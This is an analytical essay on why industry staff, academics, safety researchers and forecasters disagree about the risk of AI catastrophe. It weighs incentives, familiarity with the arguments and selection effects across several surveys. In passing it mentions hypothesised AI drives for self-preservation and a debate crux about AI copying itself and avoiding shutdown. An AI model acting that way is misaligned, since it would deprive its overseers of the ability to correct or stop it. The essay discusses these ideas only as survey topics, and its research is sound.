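Older fields offer evidence about real jobs, though people were not randomly assigned to those jobs. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed toxicologists and members of the public about chemical risks. Toxicologists in industry considered chemicals more benign than academic and government toxicologists did. All the toxicologists had training in the same science, so a lack of expertise does not obviously explain the difference.

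Industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests are valid in general, but many of them no longer trusted the method when asked about tests showing that a chemical causes cancer. Selection alone would not easily explain this, because the same people judged the same kind of evidence differently when its conclusion was inconvenient. They may also have had scientific reasons, since cancer tests often use far higher doses than people would ever encounter.

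In *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy and nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers. Independently of discipline, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories.

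The example of the federal scientists suggests that profit does not explain all of these differences. They did not work for a profit-making company, but the federal government had promoted nuclear power for decades and was responsible for finding somewhere to put the waste. An organisation's mission may influence its staff as much as its revenue does, and this could also be true of a nonprofit devoted to preventing AI catastrophe. People may also have chosen employers whose mission they already shared, and neither survey could rule this out.

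In both fields the industry's interest was clear, because a chemical company gains nothing from the belief that its product causes cancer. AI companies, however, may benefit from the belief that their product is dangerously powerful. This could explain why industry and academic researchers gave the same median extinction estimate in the AI Impacts survey, while a comparable survey of toxicologists found a gap. The medians could also be equal because pay has no effect.

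### Company money in universities

Another weakness of the comparison between industry and academia is that many academics take company money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) examined the funding of computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among the AI faculty whose funding they could establish, more than half had received money from large technology companies. They compared this with the tobacco industry's support for academic research, which had helped cigarette companies look responsible, influence the questions scientists asked and find sympathetic experts.

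If company money affects beliefs, comparing industry with academia would understate the effect, because some academics also receive company funding. Suppose working in industry lowers a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, company funding lowers an academic's estimate by the same amount, and half of academics have such funding. The average gap between industry and academia would then be only 2 points. A better survey would ask academics who funds them and compare those with and without company money. The AI Impacts results don't include this breakdown.

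The tobacco comparison shows that companies can use research funding in this way, but Abdalla and Abdalla did not measure whether funded academics thought AI was safer than other academics did. The parallel is also imperfect, because tobacco companies wanted to cast doubt on a harm that had already killed many of their customers, while some AI companies publicly warn of harms that have not happened.

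*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to over 11 percent in 2020. These papers received more citations than others, and they increasingly cited one another. That could give company-funded work a large influence on what the field considers important, although the higher citation counts may only reflect companies choosing the strongest researchers.

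In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2026) found that about half of the social media research in leading journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these papers did not disclose them. Research with such ties focused less on the effects of platform-wide features. Company money is therefore most likely to affect which questions academics study. An academic could work on problems that suit the funder for a whole career without changing their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe.

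### How much pay and funding can explain

Incentives are a good explanation for people's silence about their employers, as OpenAI's exit agreement shows, and they probably contribute to the small difference between industry and academic researchers' views on using public data for training.

Pay, careers and research funding explain differences in catastrophe estimates less well. In the 2022 tournament, the median extinction estimate was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI specialists. An effect as large as the one found in debaters would account for only about a sixth of that gap on a logarithmic scale. A shared source of money also cannot explain why philanthropically funded safety researchers disagree so widely with one another.

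A frontier laboratory could test this explanation fairly cheaply. Coxon said that Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months. The company could ask new staff to estimate the probability of catastrophe anonymously before they start, and again after five and seven months. Between the last two surveys, most staff would learn little, but they would receive valuable shares. The first survey would be needed because staff would expect the shares from the start, so some of the effect on their beliefs might appear earlier. Their willingness to criticise the company in public might also change at six months, perhaps in the opposite direction, because they could then resign without losing those shares.

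## Knowledge of AI and of the risk arguments as an explanation

People who know the arguments for AI catastrophe tend to be more worried than people who do not, and hearing those arguments can raise newcomers' estimates of the risk within about an hour. But well-informed people can still disagree widely after weeks of discussion, so knowledge probably explains only part of the differences between groups. Technical skill and early access to new models seem to explain even less.

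### What each group knows

An engineer can be very good at training models without having read any argument that they might escape human control. A safety researcher at a nonprofit may know all those arguments but have no access to the laboratories' unreleased models. The table gives rough judgements of what is typical, and individuals vary a lot.

| Group | Technical knowledge of AI | Familiarity with arguments about catastrophe | Access to unreleased models |
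|---|---|---|---|
| University machine-learning researchers | High | Often low | Rare |
| Frontier laboratory staff | High in technical roles | Very high on safety teams, mixed elsewhere | Common |
| Safety researchers outside laboratories | Moderate to high | Very high | Mainly those who test models for laboratories |
| Economists | Usually low | Usually low | Rare |
| Superforecasters | Usually low | Low, except among those who have debated the subject | Rare |

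Catastrophe estimates follow the column on arguments most closely, since safety researchers give the highest figures. Technical knowledge leaves room for almost any opinion. In a survey of AI researchers from December 2024, evidently the AI Impacts round of that month, the lower and upper quartiles for extinction or extreme disempowerment were 1 and 25 percent, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

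### Field's survey of safety concepts

Field measured familiarity directly. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS conference papers but also about 100 PhD students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Roughly 10 percent replied. His percentages for respondents' jobs fit 86 people rather than the full 111, which would mean only eight were safety researchers.

Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table shows six of the eight.

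| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals tend to want some of the same things, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
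| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to model how connected variables depend on one another | 41% |

Instrumental convergence is central to many arguments that humans could lose control of AI, yet only 21 percent of Field's respondents knew the concept fairly well or well. His abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it, which his results do not support.

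People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Some 43 percent were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", although many of them presumably train models that way. Similarly, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, which is much of what "instrumental convergence" means.

The answers suggested two clusters of opinion. The first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", is the view that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is generally overstated. The second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", is the view that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who leaned towards the tool view tended to want AGI sooner.

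These clusters group beliefs rather than people. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant, which can happen even when most respondents hold a mixture of beliefs from both clusters. Average answers to most of the tool statements were near the middle of the scale, so the survey does not show that the field has split into two camps.

### How strongly familiarity and concern go together

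People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5 percent of the variance in answers. The link looks stronger in another comparison, where 15 percent of respondents familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the others.

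The second comparison depends heavily on the safety researchers. The 15 percent seems to be three of about 20 people. The averages for safety researchers are consistent with a group of seven, and their average answer on switching off AI was so low that none of the seven can have agreed. If all seven were familiar with scalable oversight, leaving them out raises the figure from 15 to 23 percent (3 of 13). With so few people, the remaining difference from 41 percent could easily be due to chance.

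Field concludes that scepticism about AI risk may stem more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. That may be true of some engineers. But much of the evidence is that safety researchers know the safety literature and are worried, and they might be worried for other reasons.

His results give little support to the idea that technical knowledge makes people worried. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts than the rest. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Safety researchers were also the most inclined to think existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI, so the groups disagreed about the technology as well as the danger.

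### Does thinking cause worry, or worry cause thinking?

The 2023 AI Impacts survey found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 9 percent among researchers who had thought a lot about the subject and 5 percent among those who had thought little about it. But Grace and colleagues warned that some researchers may have thought more about the subject because they were already worried.

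An invented example shows how this could produce the whole difference. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers put the risk at 10 percent, the other 60 put it at 5 percent, and thinking about the subject never changes anyone's estimate. Three-quarters of the more worried group choose to think about it a lot, but only a quarter of the others do. Among those who think about it a lot, 30 answer 10 percent and 15 answer 5 percent, so their median is 10 percent. Among the rest, 10 answer 10 percent and 45 answer 5 percent, so their median is 5 percent.

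Even if thinking caused the entire difference in the real survey, much of the gap with safety specialists would remain unexplained. The odds at 9 percent are 1.9 times those at 5 percent, while the odds given by machine-learning researchers and guests at the 2026 summit differ by a factor of 6.3. On a logarithmic scale, the first difference is about a third of the second.

A better test is to assign the information at random, as Field did in a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four passages. Three were warnings, one each by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about malicious uses of AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

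Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field could not distinguish the change from no effect. He suggests that people find the two outlooks hard to revise. The experiment may also have been too weak to show an effect, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached it, about 22 per passage. The result is evidence against the idea that a few pages can turn most sceptical researchers into worried ones, but not against a slower effect.

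### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people far more time in its 2023 debate between 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament and had stood out for their careful reasoning. The organisers chose worried participants they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent.

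The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk recommended by Open Philanthropy staff. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for "cruxes", meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, and most sceptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

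| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

After all this work, the least worried member of the worried group still gave a higher estimate than the most worried sceptic. Six worried participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised them, while some sceptics had raised theirs and others had lowered them. Three participants attributed their change to the growing attention to AI, and only one other cited something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose.

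The participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. They still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

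The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a median probability of 40 percent, and the sceptics 30 percent, to a list of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. Many sceptics evidently accepted that AI could eventually go very badly, so their low estimates for 2100 did not come from ignorance of the basic argument for AI risk.

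Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from what happened to less intelligent species after a more intelligent one arrived. They also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps. More facts about AI would not easily settle which starting point is better.

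New evidence might eventually narrow the disagreement, but the participants did not expect it to narrow much by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average.

That average weights both possible answers by how likely each participant thinks they are. In an illustration by Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried person who puts the risk at 25 percent sees a 20 percent chance of some event. Their estimate will fall to 6.2 percent if the event happens and rise to 29.7 percent if it does not. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, is still 25, because anyone who expected the news to raise their estimate on balance should already have raised it. A question can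 therefore be very informative to one person without bringing two people's estimates closer together.

The sceptics may have been unusually hard to persuade. They had already spent months in the 2022 tournament without becoming worried, and the organisers wanted people who disagreed strongly. An engineer who had never heard the arguments might respond quite differently.

### One evening at Harvard

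A public event at Harvard in March 2026 included more people of that kind. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matches the two sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people present.

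The main question used AI Impacts' wording on extinction and disempowerment but added the assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
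|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The attendees least familiar with the topic changed their answers the most. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed theirs, which is too few to show that experts generally became less worried.

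The audience was far from typical. Its median estimate before Soares spoke was about 50 percent, ten times the AI Impacts median from 2023. The wording partly explains this gap, but Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people chose to attend an event with a provocative title.

Familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the event. This may not contradict Field, because unworried people who knew little about the subject had little reason to attend. If the newcomers who attended were all worried, any link between familiarity and concern would disappear from the sample even if it existed in the wider population.

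The study also had no control group, and participants took the second survey immediately after the talk, when some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares helped write the paper, though this matters less when people answer anonymously. A persuasive sceptic might have lowered newcomers' estimates by as much. The evidence shows that newcomers change their views easily, but not that learning about the subject always makes them more worried.

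The Harvard results, compared with those of the eight-week project, suggest that a first encounter with the arguments matters more than later ones. If so, familiarity with the arguments could explain a fair amount of the gap between safety researchers and engineers who have never read safety research, but much less of the disagreement between worried specialists and superforecasters who have already debated them.

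### Can anyone know the probability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that no group has special knowledge that would support a probability of human extinction from AI. They republished the essay under this title in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2026, more than two years after it first appeared.

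Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability of extinction by AI to a sceptic. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, for example, provide no evidence about whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. Scientists can use physics to calculate the risk from asteroids, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they think a probability based on it can be a guess presented as a measurement.

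Some experts share these doubts. Hinton recently called a 10 percent chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026). Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, says such estimates are "better understood as prophecies" because they all rely on crucial assumptions that nobody can test (Los Angeles Times, *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own*, 2026).

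Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about governments imposing burdensome rules, such as limits on openly released models, because of forecasts that those governments can't justify to the people affected. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

The best reply is that governments must act on some judgement of the risk even if nobody puts a number on it. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that causes $1 trillion in losses. The rule is worth the cost if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.2 percent. A government that rejects the rule on cost grounds is acting as if the chance were lower, and it has no better theory or past data than a government that accepts it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concedes that subjective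 expert assessment may be the best evidence available, although he recommends other ways to express uncertainty.

This reply shows that judgement is unavoidable, but not whose judgement to use. Forecasts of smaller events may help, because people will be able to observe whether some of them occur. Harford describes a new project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. They currently put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050.

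If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, differences in knowledge could still cause groups to give different estimates, because an argument can change someone's estimate without justifying any particular number. But knowing more arguments would not by itself make a group's estimate more trustworthy.

### Do laboratory staff know more because they see models early?

After Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings in September 2026, many people assumed that those who build AI must know best how dangerous it is. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises this assumption. One argument for the assumption is that laboratory staff use new models months before anyone else.

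Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, including 11 current or former employees of frontier companies and nine academics. The academics were more sceptical than the frontier company researchers that AI would improve itself at an explosive rate. Frontier researchers' early access to new models might explain this, but people who expect explosive progress may also be more likely to join a frontier company. The sample was small, and ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations.

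A rough calculation suggests that the advantage of seeing models early was modest, at least until recently. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. Between autumn 2023 and December 2024, the mean extinction estimate in the AI Impacts surveys rose by 2.1 percentage points, and the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved five years earlier. If seeing better models caused all of that change, a six-month lead would raise a catastrophe estimate by about one percentage point and bring a timeline forward by about two years.

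The lead could grow if companies keep their most capable models internal. According to the abstract of the interview study, 17 of the 25 researchers expected models with advanced coding or research skills to be increasingly reserved for use inside companies or governments. When the question was narrowed to models capable of AI research, half of the 20 researchers with a clear answer expected laboratories to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. Those who expected internal use thought laboratories would want to deny competitors the benefit and save scarce computing power for their own research. Others said that companies need revenue to satisfy investors, which gives them a reason to release the models.

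Early access does not always raise people's expectations of a model, as Anthropic's staff poll on Claude Opus 4.6 showed. It does not produce agreement either, since the Anthropic employees who signed the July letter held very different views on how dangerous the current pace is.

Insiders know things about their colleagues and their company that outsiders don't. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) argues that Coxon could testify to how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think but was speculating on other points. But an estimate of extinction risk also depends on biology, weapons and how governments respond. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* argues that most worried insiders know very little about the fields they expect the danger to come from.

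Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts show how uneven knowledge of AI can be. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, he correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents. He wrote it in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, so his successes did not depend on seeing its unreleased models. But most of his political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts did not hold up, as Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out*.

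## Selection into fields, jobs and survey samples as an explanation

Selection could explain the whole gap between safety researchers' catastrophe estimates and those of AI researchers in general, without anyone having changed their mind. Some founders and employees of frontier laboratories clearly held their views before they took their jobs, but a few well-known cases don't show how common this is. Selection also affects who answers surveys. A fairly small difference between people who replied and people who did not could have raised the AI Impacts median of 5 percent, though the median is probably not solely the result of worried people choosing to reply.

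### How a worried field can form without persuasion

In an invented example, each of 1,000 researchers holds one of three views about the chance of catastrophe, and those who are more worried are more likely to take up safety work.

| Catastrophe estimate | Researchers | Chance of entering safety work | Entrants | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 1% | 8 | 792 |
| 10% | 150 | 10% | 15 | 135 |
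| 40% | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Mean estimate | 5.1% | | 24.3% | 4.1% |
| Median estimate | 2% | | 40% | 2% |

The 48 entrants' median estimate is 20 times that of the 1,000 researchers they came from, even though neither new information nor money changed anyone's mind. Their departure lowers the mean among the remaining researchers by only one percentage point. The entrants' median also depends heavily on a few people. If three fewer of the most worried researchers had entered, it would have fallen from 40 to 10 percent, while the entrants' mean would have fallen only to 23 percent.

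Entry rates of 1 and 50 percent are extreme, but the real gap requires much weaker selection. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, answers to the general extinction question had a mean of 16.2 percent and a standard deviation of 23 points. Suppose each researcher's chance of entering safety work were proportional to their estimate, so that someone at 20 percent was twice as likely to enter as someone at 10. The entrants' mean would be the average squared estimate divided by the average estimate:

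(23² + 16.2²) / 16.2 ≈ 49 percent

Invited guests at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave a mean estimate of 34 percent for the chance of catastrophe. If the likelihood of entering the field rose linearly with a person's estimate, someone at 50 percent would need to be only about five times as likely to enter as someone at zero to produce that mean. A difference of that size seems plausible for a field that works on preventing catastrophe.

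This calculation assumes that safety researchers come from the same pool as conference authors, but some trained in philosophy or policy. The summit's question covered extinction from any cause, not just AI. The calculation shows only that selection could be enough to produce the gap. Learning the arguments could produce it too, so it matters whether researchers became concerned before or after they entered the field.

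### Views that came before the job

Founders of each of the three best-known frontier laboratories wrote about the dangers of AI before their companies existed. Shane Legg discussed the risks of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Sam Altman wrote in a February 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and OpenAI launched that December. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google, co-wrote a 2016 paper on preventing accidents in AI systems and helped found Anthropic about five years later.

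Some employees of AI companies also expressed their views on AI before they were hired. Joe Carlsmith put the risk from power-seeking AI above 10 percent about three years before he joined Anthropic, and Daniel Kokotajlo published detailed forecasts of rapid AI progress before he joined OpenAI.

A laboratory's salary or shares can't have first given these people their views, but earlier incentives could have. Carlsmith, for example, already worked for a funder concerned about AI risk. Founders are a poor guide to their employees' views. Someone who starts a company to build AGI has almost certainly thought about AGI for years, whereas an engineer who joins when the company has thousands of staff may just want an interesting, well-paid job.

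Asking safety researchers why they chose the work would help only partly, because people who became worried on the job may remember having always been worried. A better study would ask applicants to safety fellowships for an anonymous estimate of AI risk when they apply, and ask both the accepted and the rejected again two years later. If the gap between safety researchers and others comes mainly from selection, both groups should start with high estimates and keep them. If it comes mainly from the work, the estimates of those accepted should rise more. Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those narrowly rejected would be especially useful, since they probably differ little in other ways.

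### Why laboratories may attract both the worried and the unworried

People who expect very powerful AI soon have more reason to join a company trying to build it than people who think it is a century away. Some expect great benefits or profits and want to bring them about. Others expect danger and want to influence how the company deals with it. Because of this selection, laboratory staff should have shorter timelines than other researchers, but not necessarily a different average estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

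Suppose a laboratory hires 90 of the 1,000 researchers in the invented example: 80 who estimate 2 percent, 3 who estimate 10 percent and 7 who estimate 40 percent. Their average estimate is 5.2 percent, almost the same as the average for all 1,000. Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that selection had no effect, although the laboratory hired 10 percent of the least worried researchers, 2 percent of those in between and 14 percent of the most worried.

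If four of the seven most worried employees then resign, the average among the remaining 86 falls to 3.6 percent. If those four start a rival laboratory, its average begins at 40 percent. The two companies now appear to have taught their staff very different things about AI, although the difference arose only because people changed employers.

Selection of this kind may have happened when a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. It could explain why a higher share of Anthropic's staff signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, though so could the support of Anthropic's leaders. The effect can also grow over time, because a company that loses its most worried employees may find it harder to recruit others like them, while a rival with a reputation for caution may attract more of them.

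### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

Selection was a common explanation for differences in timelines well before these companies became prominent. Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, set out the reasoning in the 2010s in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. A person's timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as their general optimism. Optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, so AI researchers are likely to expect faster progress than equally well-informed people chosen at random. The same should happen when some AI researchers decide to specialise in AGI.

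AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares groups using MIRI's dataset of public predictions. For each person, AI Impacts worked out the first year by which that person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
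| Others | 6 | 2101 |

Selection would produce this order, but the evidence is weak. The samples are tiny, and the predictions span at least 12 years. AI Impacts acknowledges that AGI researchers may also have known something their colleagues did not.

AI Impacts nevertheless suggested that the bias was probably no larger than the gaps between the groups. But the bias could be larger if expertise pushes forecasts in the opposite direction. For example, if selection made AGI researchers' predicted dates 30 years earlier and their extra knowledge made them 12 years later, the gap would be 18 years, as in the table, even though selection had shifted the dates by 30.

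Public predictions are also subject to selection, because not everyone with a view publishes it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the 21st century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it. A later researcher would find five predictions with a median in the 2020s, although the median of all ten views is about 2050. Systematic surveys reduce this problem because they also ask people who would not have volunteered a date.

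A selected group can still be right. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers in general gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2060. By December 2024 that date had moved to 2042, closer to the one AGI researchers had given years earlier. Similarly, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that the leaders of AI companies have been too optimistic but also among the most accurate about recent progress. It recommends surveying a wider range of AI researchers to reduce selection effects, without ignoring the views of the people closest to the technology.

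### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

An older survey shows how much a headline figure can depend on which groups reply. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report answers from 170 people surveyed in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a less demanding milestone than the one in the AI Impacts surveys. They then asked respondents to assume such machines would exist and to divide 100 percent probability among five outcomes for humanity, the worst being an existential catastrophe.

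| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for an even chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |

The median dates span only ten years, but the highest catastrophe estimate is four times the lowest. According to Müller and Bostrom, the AGI group was committed to pursuing general AI, and most of its members did technical work. This group gave the earliest date and the highest probability of catastrophe, so enthusiasm for AGI evidently did not make people less worried about it.

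Participants in the philosophy conference were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily, but their estimate of the chance of catastrophe was more than twice that of the most cited authors. A simple split between optimists and pessimists about the technology therefore doesn't fit these results either. The conference participants may have known the arguments about catastrophe better, or an interest in such questions may have brought them to the conference.

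People in the two more worried groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and they replied at much higher rates than the others. The invitation named both researchers and mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. The uneven response rates raised the mean catastrophe estimate for all respondents, which was 18 percent. Weighting each group by the number of people invited instead of the number who replied gives about 12 percent. Even this lower estimate is reliable only if the 90 percent of the Greek association who did not reply thought like the 10 percent who did.

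### Who answered the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts tried to avoid such problems in 2023 by writing to every author it could reach at six venues, rather than choosing experts or asking people to pass the survey on. Its approach was broader than that of the 2022 forecasting tournament, where many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, or the economic study by Karger and colleagues, in which 2.5 percent of the people contacted took part.

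Grace and colleagues' survey invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and they followed it with several reminders. They paid each participant $50 for a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes, after a pilot in which offering payment substantially raised the response rate. With these measures, the response rate was 15 percent, so the views of the other 85 percent are unknown.

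To see which groups were underrepresented, the researchers looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

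These imbalances probably did little to exaggerate concern. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median extinction estimate, and seniority had little effect on answers about extremely bad outcomes. AI Impacts notes that respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner and gave higher extinction estimates, so including more of them would have made the results more alarming.

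Opinions are harder to check than job titles. AI Impacts relies mainly on four pieces of evidence:

- About 95 percent of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few left in protest at the questions on extinction.
- Only 10.3 percent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which is a rough upper limit on the share of committed safety researchers.
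- Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same 5 percent median as the whole sample.
- In 2022, invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of MIRI and Oxford, brought similar response rates.

The second item is stronger than it looks. If all of those 10.3 percent gave high estimates and none belonged in the sample, removing them would move the median to roughly the current 45th percentile, which AI Impacts says is also 5 percent. The mean is more sensitive to selection. If selection had added worried people who made up 5 percent of respondents and gave an average estimate of 60 percent, removing them would lower the mean from 16.2 to 13.9 percent.

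However, none of these checks can show what sceptics who didn't respond would have said. The answers from researchers who had thought little about AI risk show that enthusiasts did not produce the median, but these researchers may not resemble people who have thought about the subject, consider it nonsense and delete the survey invitation. Scientific American reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk.

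About 15 percent of those who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most the first three pages of questions, and extinction came up only on the third, so AI Impacts doubts that many left because of it. In 2024, it asked people who declined to take part why they had done so. Only 12 explained, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions. Their objections included that such surveys help campaigns to slow AI down and that they draw attention away from present problems.

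A small difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents could change the survey's main result. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent. The response rate was 15 percent, so the median for everyone invited would be below 5 percent if fewer than about 49 percent of non-respondents shared that view. The claim that the typical AI researcher sees at least a 5 percent risk is therefore less secure than one might expect from a sample of 2,778. But even if half of all researchers put the risk just below 5 percent, the other half would still take the possibility of disaster seriously.

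### Did sponsors shape the questions?

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the AI Impacts survey, and both have strong ties to people who worry about AI risk. Critics quoted by Scientific American think this affected the survey's questions. Dietterich objected that some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences.

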